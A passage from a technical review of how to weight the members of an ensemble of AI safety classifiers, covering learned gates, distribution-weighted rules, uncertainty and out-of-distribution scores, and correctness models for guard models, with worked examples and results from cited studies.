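| Toxic or offensive | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Toxic or hate | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Toxic or severely toxic | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Obscene or threat | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The original members are models of unsafe text, trained without any safe examples. The second type are ordinary classifiers trained on both safe and unsafe text, and the gate has almost no advantage with them. Most safety classifiers in use resemble the second type, so the headline gain is a poor guide to what a gate would add to them.

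The gate may also be doing much of the classifying itself. On the "toxic or offensive" task, the "offensive" member alone has an AUC of 0.62. When Wang added the "hate" member, which has an AUC of 0.66 alone, the plain average rose to only 0.64 but AID rose to 0.88. If one member's scores are generally higher than the other's, a gate can raise the score of any text by shifting weight to that member. The gate would then be acting as a safety classifier trained on the 2,000 labels. Wang did not compare AID with a classifier trained directly on the same embeddings, which would have tested this explanation.

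Wang also tried three ways to set the weights without labels for the task. One uses the similarity between a text and the average of each member's training texts. The other two estimate the posterior probabilities in the theorem by fitting Gaussian distributions, either to the SBERT embeddings or to those of another network. On "toxic or offensive" they scored 0.72, 0.64 and 0.55 respectively, so only the first beat the plain average, by 0.01. Wang attributes the two Gaussian results to poor estimates of the posterior probabilities. The theorem gives the right weights when the densities are known, but the densities of text are hard to estimate.

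### A worked Gaussian case

With known densities, input-dependent weights can make a very large difference. Wang considers inputs that are single numbers. Let safe inputs have mean 0, and let unsafe inputs come equally often from a source with mean −3 and a source with mean 4, all with unit variance. Each member knows the density of one unsafe source. With equal weights, the score is

$$s(x) = \tfrac12\ln p_1(x) + \tfrac12\ln p_2(x) - \ln p_0(x) = 0.5x - 6.25.$$

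This score always rises with $x$, so it usually ranks the second unsafe group above the safe inputs and the first group below them. The difference between two independent inputs has variance 2, so a random input from the first group outranks a random safe one with probability $\Phi(-3/\sqrt2) = 0.017$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the second group the probability is $\Phi(4/\sqrt2) = 0.998$. The AUC is the average of the two, about 0.507, barely better than chance.

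The adaptive weight on the first member is $w_1(x) = 1/(1+e^{7(x-0.5)})$, and the second member gets the rest.

| Input $x$ | Equal-weight score | Adaptive weights | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (typical of unsafe source 1) | −7.75 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 0 (typical safe input) | −6.25 | 0.97 and 0.03 | −4.60 |
| 4 (typical of unsafe source 2) | −4.25 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 8.00 |

Adaptive weights score both unsafe groups well above the safe one, which raises the AUC to about 0.98. Wang's second theorem states that equal weights give an AUC of at most 0.5 in cases like this one. The exact value is slightly higher because the proof includes only unsafe inputs from the first source. The difference is tiny when both sources are far from the safe inputs, and it doesn't affect the argument for adaptive weights.

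### When only the mix of sources changes

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) proposed weights of the same form for combining predictors trained on different sources. Let $D_i$ be the distribution of the inputs on which member $i$ was trained, safe and unsafe together, and let $\lambda_i$ be the share of source $i$ among the inputs met in use. The distribution-weighted rule is

$$p(x) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j D_j(x)}\,p_i(x).$$

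Suppose the three sources in the running example are equally common, and the request is 200 times as likely in B's training data as in A's and twice as likely as in C's. The weights are then 0.003 for A, 0.664 for B and 0.332 for C. These weights give a score of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Assume that each member has an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own source, and that the same text has the same right label in every source. If the loss is convex, as log loss is, the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the losses. The denominator of the weights is also the density of the mixture, $D_\lambda(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j D_j(x)$, so it cancels:

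$$\sum_x D_\lambda(x)\,\ell\bigl(p(x),y\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_x D_i(x)\,\ell\bigl(p_i(x),y\bigr) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The ensemble is therefore at least as good on the mixture as the worst member is on its own source. This guarantee holds only if the inputs in use are a mixture of the sources. For a prompt unlike those in any source, every $D_i(x)$ is close to zero, and the weights are ratios of tiny numbers that nobody can estimate well.

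Developers can avoid estimating densities. The weight on member $i$ is the probability that the input came from source $i$, so a classifier trained to tell the sources apart estimates it directly. A gate of this kind is easy to correct when the mix changes. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, use the correction

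$$g_i^{\text{new}}(x) \propto g_i(x)\,\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{new}}}{\lambda_i^{\text{old}}},$$

followed by rescaling so that the weights sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to the source of the input instead of its label. Suppose 90% of the gate's training prompts were English and 10% Swahili, and traffic in use is half and half. If a prompt that mixes the two languages gets weights of 0.60 for the English member and 0.40 for the Swahili one, the corrected weights are 0.14 and 0.86.

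The new mix is usually unknown, but developers can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. Suppose that on held-out data the gate classifies 80% of Swahili prompts and 5% of English prompts as Swahili. If it classifies 42.5% of live traffic as Swahili, the true Swahili share $q$ satisfies $0.80q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.425$, so $q$ is 0.5. This works only if the Swahili prompts in live traffic resemble those in the held-out data.

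Prashant and colleagues tested the approach on US census data, where the hidden source was membership of a group, such as people with disabilities. In three of their five tasks, the minority group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. Compared with ordinary training, the approach raised accuracy from 0.552 to 0.658 in predicting long commutes and from 0.670 to 0.709 in predicting employment. In another task, which used several sources of data, the gain was only 0.003. The method assumes that every group in the test data also appears in training, and that the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same. If a new group appears, the ratio $\lambda_i^{\text{new}}/\lambda_i^{\text{old}}$ can only redistribute weight among ensemble members trained on the old groups.

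### Gates for degraded inputs

Most direct tests of gates on damaged inputs come from computer vision, where researchers can add noise or blur in controlled amounts. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned one image classifier on clean images, one on a mix of clean and noisy images, and one on a mix of clean and blurred images. They used validation images to compute the best weights for combining the three under each type and level of distortion, then trained a small gate to predict those weights from the image alone. The best weights for individual images turned out to be too hard to predict.

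The figures below are accuracies on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of common objects, averaged over all levels of distortion. An accuracy of 1 would mean that every prediction was right.

| | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Member trained on clean images | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Member trained with noise | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Member trained with blur | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| One network trained with both | 0.80 | 0.68 |
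| Plain average of the three members | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Hard gate | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Softmax gate | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Across four datasets, the softmax gate beat the plain average by 0.04 to 0.13, taking noise and blur together. It beat a single network trained on both distortions by only 0.02 to 0.05, even though the ensemble had about three times as many parameters.

These results are for distortions that the gate was trained on. Dodge and Karam did not test it on a third kind, such as fog. Across the four datasets, training a member on one distortion changed its accuracy on the other by between −0.03 and +0.05 relative to the clean member. The gate would therefore probably have no good member to choose for a distortion that none of the members had trained on.

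A gate has more information to use when the members use different sensors. In *Choosing Smartly*, Mees, Eitel and Burgard (2017) combined a network that detects people in colour images with one that detects them in depth images, both taken from a mobile robot. Darkness and motion blur affect the colour camera, while the depth sensor does poorly outdoors and at long range. The researchers froze the two networks and trained a gate on a separate validation set. The gate took the networks' internal features as input instead of raw pixels.

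On a test drive from a dark building into a dim street, the ensemble with the softmax gate had an average precision of 80.4%, compared with 70.0% for the colour network alone, 71.6% for the depth network and 71.1% for their plain average. A hard gate, which chooses a single member, did no better than the average, at 71.0%. In one dark frame, the softmax gate still gave the colour network a weight of 0.38. Dodge and Karam's hard gate scored only 0.01 or 0.02 lower than their softmax gate, so the loss in performance from choosing a single member varies a lot between ensembles. Mees and colleagues recorded their training and test sequences with the same robot and did not withhold any condition from training to test the gate on it.

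A more recent experiment comes closer to such a test. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on daytime driving images and another on night-time ones, froze both, and trained a gate on the two sets together. Gates sometimes give nearly all the weight to one member regardless of the input, so the researchers also tried loss terms that reward using the members more evenly. They compared the gate with a conventional ensemble that merges the two detectors' outputs by a fixed procedure. The test data included a set of images taken at dawn or dusk and a set whose time of day was marked "undefined". Neither the detectors nor the gate had seen these images in training.

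| Test images | Mean change in average precision with the gate (percentage points) | Variants in which the gate did better |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | +0.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Night-time | +0.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Dawn or dusk | +0.3 | 4 of 6 |
| Undefined | −1.7 | 0 of 6 |

The rows summarise six variants of the detector. The gate always helped slightly on the conditions in its training data and always hurt on the "undefined" images. One would expect this if the gate weights the members well only near its training data. The evidence is limited because there are fewer than 1,900 "undefined" images and it is unclear from the label how they differ from the others. A single detector trained on both day and night images matched or beat the gated ensemble in most comparisons, which Pavlitska and colleagues attribute to its exposure to the full range of data. On night-time images, it beat the night-time specialist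 in all six variants.

### Hard gates for guard models

For guard models, developers often want a hard gate because each member takes a lot of compute to run. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one that chooses between a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, and a larger one with eight billion parameters. They labelled each training example 1 if the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong, and 0 otherwise. They trained a small network to predict this label, and the system runs the larger model only when the prediction exceeds a threshold. Because few examples had the label 1, they added seven machine-written paraphrases of every example.

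To measure the possible gain, they computed the F1 of an oracle gate, a hypothetical gate that always picks a correct member when there is one. On the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and responses, the small model scored 0.670, the larger Llama Guard 0.705, and the oracle 0.810. The oracle used the larger model on only 5% of the examples. It beat the larger model because the smaller one was right on some examples that the larger one got wrong.

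The trained gate can't match this, because it has to predict which examples have the label 1. Lee and colleagues scored these predictions with F1. They compared the gate with a simple rule that runs the larger model when the entropy of the smaller model's output is above 0.5 bits, which means a confidence below about 0.89.

| F1 for finding examples that need the larger model | Entropy rule | SafeRoute |
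|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (source of the gate's training data) | 0.295 | 0.543 |
| ToxicChat | 0.400 | 0.568 |
| XSTest | 0.247 | 0.499 |
| HarmBench | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.417 | 0.350 |

The gate was trained only on WildGuardMix, so the other four rows test it on new datasets. It kept its advantage on three of them, which is better evidence of generalisation than any of the vision experiments provide. On OpenAI's set it did worse than the entropy rule, and it did so again when Granite Guardian 3 8B replaced the larger Llama Guard. The combined system's safety decisions were about as accurate as those of the larger model alone, so it missed much of the oracle's advantage.

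The entropy rule would fail in the running example if A were the small model, because A's confidence of 0.98 would keep the request from reaching a larger one. The rule also indicates only whether the small model is likely to be wrong, not whether the larger one would be right. SafeRoute can learn both from its labels, and it reads the small model's last internal layer, which may carry information about the input that the final score omits. When Lee and colleagues used features from a separate text encoder instead, the gate overfitted badly. Adding the larger model's features improved accuracy, but computing them made the system slower than running the larger model on everything.

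Lee and colleagues also bound the cost of a bad choice:

$$R_{\text{gate}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})},$$

where $R$ is the expected log loss and $M$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' losses. A gate that chooses wrongly on 4% of inputs can thus add at most $0.2M$ to the loss. Both $M$ and the probability refer to the inputs met in use. A low error rate on WildGuardMix therefore does not limit the loss on other traffic, and $M$ can be large if one of the guard models is confidently wrong there.

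Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, avoid a learned gate altogether. They start from the observation that the same malicious query may get a refusal from one chatbot and a harmful answer from another, and so train part of the guard model separately for each chatbot it protects. The guard has one shared adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen language model, and one further adapter per chatbot. The system knows which chatbot it is protecting and selects the adapter by name, much as the gate in Jacobs and Jordan's early demonstration received a label for the task. It then blends the outputs of the two adapters inside the model:

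$$\hat y = Wx + \gamma\,\mathrm{LoRA}_{\text{shared}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{LoRA}_{\text{chatbot}}(x),$$

where $W$ holds the frozen weights. Performance peaked with $\gamma$ at about 0.7.

With GPT-3.5 as the protected chatbot, LS-Guard had an F1 of 0.89. Removing the chatbot's own adapter lowered this to 0.87, and removing the shared adapter lowered it to 0.86. LS-Guard also beat the strongest rival in each of nine comparisons, which covered three datasets outside its training data and three protected chatbots, by 0.012 to 0.043. The rivals differ from LS-Guard in more than adapter selection, so these comparisons don't isolate what selection contributes under shift.

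This kind of selection doesn't depend on the prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt can't skew the weights. The drawback is that every prompt to a given chatbot gets the same blend. If the chatbot's adapter does poorly in a new language, its weight stays at 0.3.

### Where gates break

A learned gate is itself a classifier, so a shift that causes errors in a member can also cause errors in the gate. Suppose a gate was trained on English prompts, for which A was usually the best member, and the request in the running example has features that resemble those prompts. The gate might give A a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The linear pool would then be 0.18, compared with 0.54 under equal weights, and the system would let the request through. A gate can therefore do more harm than a plain average on the inputs that developers added it to handle.

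A gate can assign extreme weights even when an input is far from every source. In Wang's Gaussian case, an input at $x = 10$ is six standard deviations from the nearest source, yet the second member's weight there is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. The weights depend only on how likely the input is under each source relative to the others, so they can be extreme even when it is unlikely under all of them.

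This happens because the weights must sum to one. Suppose a new kind of unsafe input appears around $x = 1$ in the same example. The two members give it log-likelihood ratios of −7.5 and −4, both of which indicate that it is safe. Any weighted average lies between these two values. The adaptive weights give −4.10, close to the −4.60 of a typical safe input. If every member is wrong in the same direction, the gate can change the size of the ensemble's error but cannot correct its decision.

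Equal weights are just as ambiguous. In Dodge and Karam's experiment, the best weights were nearly equal on clean images, where all three members did well. A gate might also return equal weights on an image that none of the members can classify. Anyone using a gate's weights as an uncertainty score would need another way to tell these two cases apart.

One remedy is to give the gate an extra option for "none of the members", such as a constant score of 0.5 or a referral to a human reviewer. Weight on this option would indicate low confidence in the whole ensemble. But the gate has to learn when to use it from labelled examples, which come from sources that developers already know about. Developers can add unusual inputs to the training data and label them as unfamiliar, but the gate may then recognise only those kinds of unusual input.

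## Estimating how reliable each classifier is on an input

Instead of training a gate, developers can base the weights on separate estimates of how likely each member is to be right on the current input. For the request in the running example, a useful estimate would be low for A and high for B and C. Researchers have tried to make these estimates from the member's own output, its internal features, the input alone, or the predictions of a second model that learns when the member makes mistakes.

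### The member's own output

The cheapest estimates need only the score that a member already returns. Confidence is the most common. The entropy of the output,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

runs from 0 bits, when the member is certain, to 1 bit, when $p = 0.5$. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels, which is $|2p-1|$ for a choice between safe and unsafe.

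With two labels, all three measures depend only on how far $p$ is from 0.5, so they rank a member's predictions in the same order. They can disagree for a classifier that divides its probability among many categories of harm. In the running example, the entropies are 0.14 bits for A, 0.47 for B and 0.88 for C. A looks the most reliable on every measure, so replacing confidence with entropy doesn't help.

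*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this problem has no simple fix. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits the input, not whether the input resembles the training data. A network that tells cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. For example, a safety classifier that has seen thousands of similar questions may give a borderline question about drug doses a score near 0.5 because annotators disagree about them.

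### Repeated passes and retrained copies

If a member has learned little about a kind of input, small changes to the member may change its score a lot. Monte Carlo dropout tests this by running the same network several times with random parts of it switched off. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starting points. Let $p_1, \dots, p_S$ be the resulting scores and $\bar p$ their average. The predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$. The mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual scores:

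$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s).$$

If two copies both return 0.5, the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, because both copies give the input the same ambiguous score. If they return 0.02 and 0.98, the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.86 bits. Only the second result suggests that more training data of the same kind would help.

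Each score requires a full run of the classifier. Five copies of a guard model with eight billion parameters would take five times as much compute as one, and developers can't retrain a commercial API or apply dropout to it. The copies may also make the same mistake. If all of A's copies were trained on the same English prompts, they could all return about 0.02 for the request in the running example, and the mutual information would be close to zero.

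A system can apply the same formula to the members of an ensemble with negligible extra computation. In the running example, the average score is 0.54, the predictive entropy is nearly 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.50 bits. The mutual information correctly indicates a problem, but it is a single number for the whole ensemble and doesn't identify A as the source.

*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from a gate-weighted mixture of two networks that label every pixel of a driving scene, one trained on urban roads and the other on highways. On scenes unlike any in the training data, the mixture's predictive entropy was better calibrated than that of a plain average on almost every measure. Mutual information was less reliable. On another dataset, where all the members had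 trained on the same images, the plain average was slightly better calibrated overall.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to compare the input directly with the member's training examples. Researchers usually do this in feature space, using the list of numbers $f(x)$ that a network computes just before its output. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

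$$d(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around these means. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An input one unit from the mean along the first feature scores 1, while an input one unit away along the second scores 25, because training examples are almost never that far from the mean along the second feature.

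The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $f(x)$ to the $k$-th closest training example. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the system has to store and search the training features. Both scores need only one run of the member, but they also need its internal features and training data, which a developer who combines other companies' APIs doesn't have. If some of the training texts are available, embeddings from a public model can replace the features. Wang based one gate on this kind of similarity, and it barely beat a plain average.

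Li and colleagues identify two reasons why distances can mislead even with full access. One is that training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that don't help it separate its training classes, so new inputs may look just like old ones in feature space. When they showed dogs to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, close to the 0.5 of random scores. A safety classifier could similarly not have learned the features that would distinguish a new kind of attack.

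The other reason is that most features are irrelevant to any particular shift and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues tested four large image classifiers and found that restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

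### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is would not show how reliable a classifier is on it, because distance reflects every difference from the training data, while a prediction depends only on the features the classifier uses. A request for bomb-making instructions in archaic spelling may be far from anything in the training data, but a classifier that recognises the key words will still get it right. By contrast, "how to kill a mosquito" is close to many genuine threats because only one word makes it harmless, which may be why some guard models flag so many prompts of this kind.

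In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much the difference between unfamiliar inputs and misclassified ones matters for image classifiers. One network was 93.7% accurate on ordinary test images. As they made the images brighter, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At 80.4% accuracy, a system that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, even though these were familiar inputs.

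They then simulated a perfect detector, which knew whether each image came from the familiar dataset, and tested it on two networks with 27 kinds of unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. These altered images are the better guide for safety classifiers, because one of a safety classifier's two labels is always correct, while an image classifier has no correct label for a new class.

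Researchers should therefore test a reliability estimate on the classifier's own errors, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also recommends. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs carry some information about these errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector tested was much better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network classified correctly than from familiar ones that it misclassified. The scores thus tended to place misclassified familiar images nearer to the unfamiliar ones, which counts as a failure in a test of detection but is useful for setting weights.

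Developers can strengthen this tendency by fitting the distance score only to training examples that the network classifies correctly, so that "familiar" means "similar to inputs the network gets right". When Guérin and colleagues did this, the share of errors caught by one detector rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its precision stayed at 0.68. The improvement is small, but the change takes almost no extra work.

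### Measures of the input itself

Some estimates don't involve the members at all. A system can detect the language of a prompt, measure the blur in a camera frame, or compute the perplexity of a text, which is high when the text is improbable under a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln P(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\Bigr),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A string of random characters would have a much higher value.

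The whole ensemble shares one measurement of each input, so this takes little compute. But because the value is the same for every classifier, the system can't use it to weight one above another without a record of how each has performed on similar inputs. Suppose A is right on 95% of labelled English prompts and 60% of labelled Swahili ones. If the request in the running example is in Swahili, a language detector lets the system use the 60% figure instead of A's confidence score of 0.98. This is probably the simplest solution to the example, but it requires labelled prompts in every language that matters.

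Perplexity is a less specific signal, since harmless computer code or text in a rare language may have high perplexity, while a fluently written jailbreak may have low perplexity. *FORTRESS* (Chang and Tsai, 2025) therefore also compares each prompt with known threats. It uses perplexity to catch attacks unlike any of them, and weights the two signals dynamically alongside a language model's judgement. The whole system had an F1 of 0.916 across nine safety benchmarks, but this doesn't show how much perplexity contributes.

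### A comparison of the scores

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared many of these scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, photographs from 50 other classes, and random noise. The table gives the AUC for separating these from familiar images.

| Score | House numbers | Other classes | Noise | Average |
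|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Mutual information, 20 dropout passes | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Variance across five retrained copies | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| One minus the largest gate weight | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ray's combined score | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

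Among the standard methods, nearest neighbours had the best average, but only because it recognised noise so well. The five retrained copies did better on both sets of real photographs. Neither the retrained copies nor the 20 dropout passes improved much on plain confidence, considering how much more computation they used.

Ray's own score starts with a Mahalanobis distance, but takes features from two layers of the network and scales them to unit length first. A small network then combines this distance with the output's entropy and a measure of similarity to the class averages. Ray trained the small network on examples of house numbers and noise, so the "other classes" column is the fairest test. The combined score still leads there, by 0.03. The single network behind the confidence, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an accuracy of 87%, compared with 93% for the network behind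 Ray's score, which may account for some of the difference. The results also come from a single dataset, and they measure only how well each score detects unfamiliar images, not how well it predicts errors.

### Gate weights as an uncertainty score

The gate's poor result in the table matters because gate weights are a tempting measure of uncertainty. They are already available, and it seems natural to read evenly spread weights as a sign of doubt. *GEMINUS* (2025), a driving system with members for different kinds of scene, uses the normalised entropy of the weights to recognise ambiguous scenes:

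$$U(x) = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\ln g_i(x)}{\ln N}.$$

This is 0 when one member has all the weight and 1 when all $N$ members have equal weights.

Entropy measures how evenly the gate divides the weight, and an uneven division can favour the wrong member. In the running example, the gate misclassified the request as an English prompt, and its weights (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) have a normalised entropy of 0.58. The weights based on the prompt's true source (0.003, 0.664 and 0.332) have almost the same entropy, 0.60.

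Experiments with real gates support this. Pavlitska and colleagues found that gate entropy was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar driving scenes. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a language model on one set of science questions, then tested whether the entropy of its gates, which route tokens among sub-networks, could distinguish those questions from others. The AUC was 0.61 and 0.63 for two other sets of science questions and 0.68 for questions about medicine and law.

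Li and Wicker got a better signal by making the gate produce a probability distribution over the numbers $s_i$ that determine the weights, instead of a single value for each. Using the total variance of this distribution as the signal raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC rose a lot for medicine and law, to 0.84 and 0.83, but did not improve for the easier set of science questions. The method added about 1% to the model's computation, compared with 2.3% for one that repeatedly samples the gate's parameters. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which reports the same figures for the ordinary gate, also includes a simpler version that treats the numbers $s_i$ as independent. Its average AUC was 0.74, so modelling correlations between the numbers added little.

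In Ray's comparison, an ordinary gate's weights were a weaker sign of an unfamiliar input than a single classifier's confidence. Whole classifiers may behave differently from sub-networks, though, and a gate with a learned variance may be worth trying in a safety ensemble.

### Predicting whether a guard model is right

The most direct way to estimate a classifier's reliability is to train a separate model on its past successes and failures. SafeRoute's gate is similar in that it predicts when a large guard model will correct a small one. *CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman at Microsoft (2026), applies the idea to guard models whose internals are hidden. One motivation is privacy. If a company promises that no employee will read its customers' prompts, nobody can label live traffic to check the guard model's accuracy.

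Their correctness model takes a prompt $x$ and the guard model's decision $\hat y$ and estimates the probability that the decision matches the true label $y$:

$$c(x,\hat y) = P(y = \hat y \mid x, \hat y).$$

The study built training data for correctness models by running each guard model on labelled public datasets and recording whether each decision was right. It compared three kinds of correctness model: GPT-5.4, a general language model given instructions and ten labelled examples in context; a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task; and a small neural network that reads a text embedding of the prompt.

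Faulkner and colleagues evaluated all of them with a leave-one-dataset-out test. The evaluator withholds one dataset, trains and tunes only on the others, and tests on the withheld one, then repeats this for every dataset and averages the results. A random split into training and test examples can make a model look much better than it will be on new traffic, because examples from one dataset often share a source, style and labelling policy.

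The 13 datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, ordinary harmless prompts, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a chatbot reads. Each contributed at most 6,000 examples. The test is demanding, but withholding one dataset may leave similar attacks in the training data. For example, bipia and bipia_code both contain indirect prompt injections.

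The three guard models missed between 46% and 59% of unsafe inputs on average in these datasets. The table shows how much more often each correctness model was right than a baseline that always assumes the guard model is correct.

| Guard model | Its own accuracy | Gain with GPT-5.4 (best of three prompts) | Gain with fine-tuned Phi-4 | Gain with the embedding network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 points | +14.8 points | +14.4 points |
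| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 points | +8.2 points | +3.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | +13.6 points | +6.8 points | +1.2 points |

Individual results vary a lot around these averages. With Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline for only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompt. Phi-4 was the best of three fine-tuned models. Another of the three, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly worse than the baseline for two of the guard models.

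The largest gain, to 84% accuracy with Granite Guardian, may come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better judge of prompts than a guard model with two billion parameters. Because there are only two labels, anyone can turn a correctness model into a safety classifier by keeping the guard model's label when the prediction is "correct" and reversing it otherwise. The resulting classifier is right exactly as often as the correctness model. Faulkner and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing the correctness model with GPT-5.4 labelling the prompts directly. If the explanation is right, a developer who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every prompt might do just as well by adding it to the ensemble as another member.

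### Probabilities and rankings on unseen data

A reliability estimate is more useful as a probability than as a verdict. In these experiments, the fine-tuned models and the embedding networks returned probabilities, while GPT-5.4 returned only verdicts. The probabilities were poorly calibrated on the withheld datasets. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.206, for Phi-4 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, to 0.354, compared with 0.307 to 0.417 for always trusting the guard model with a probability of 1. Faulkner and colleagues also recalibrated the fine-tuned models' probabilities on each withheld dataset, using three standard methods fitted on the other datasets, but they report figures only for the raw probabilities. They advise against using the probabilities as estimates of a guard model's accuracy in production.

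The probabilities were better at ranking. Phi-4's average AUC for separating right decisions from wrong ones was between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the guard model. When Faulkner and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions into fifths by Phi-4's score, the guard model's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher in the top fifth than in the bottom.

A ranking like this lets a system accept the decisions most likely to be right and abstain on the rest, perhaps by sending them to a stronger classifier. Coverage is the share of decisions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over every possible cut-off:

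$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(k),$$

where $R(k)$ is the error rate among the $k$ decisions with the highest scores. Suppose there are four decisions and only the third in the ranking is wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.15. A random ranking would average 0.25, the overall error rate.

With all 13 datasets pooled, the unranked AURC was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the three guard models. The best correctness model for each lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. Even a perfect ranking would leave an AURC of about 0.06 at an error rate of 0.33 and about 0.11 at 0.44, because the average includes coverage levels at which some errors must be accepted.

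At a risk of 15%, the best correctness models let the system keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of the guard models' decisions, so even in the best case almost half of all traffic has to be handled another way. At a risk of 10%, the system keeps between 23.8% and 36.1%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from curves drawn with the test labels, whereas a developer would have to choose the cut-off without knowing the risk on new traffic. Pooling the datasets also gives a model credit for recognising which datasets are easy, as well as for finding the errors within each one.

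Faulkner and colleagues also tested a version for settings where not even a machine is allowed to read the prompt, replacing the embedding with a noisy string of 3,072 bits. The resulting ranking was still better than none, but at 10% risk the system could keep only 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two models'. The encoding evidently removes prompt details that carry much of the information about errors.

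All these tests concern ranking one guard model's decisions across many prompts. Weighting a committee requires comparing several guard models on the same prompt, which Faulkner and colleagues did not attempt. They trained a separate correctness model for each guard model, and nothing in the training ensures that the scores are comparable. If two guard models get estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, calibration errors of 0.2 could easily mean that the second is more reliable.

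## Turning reliability estimates into weights

Suppose a system estimates that A's reliability is low on the request in the running example. The system can give A's score less weight, treat the score as less certain, or ignore A. These options can lead to different decisions.

### Down-weighting, softening and removal

Let $\delta_i$ be a reliability factor for member $i$, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust). Down-weighting multiplies the member's weight by this factor and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one:

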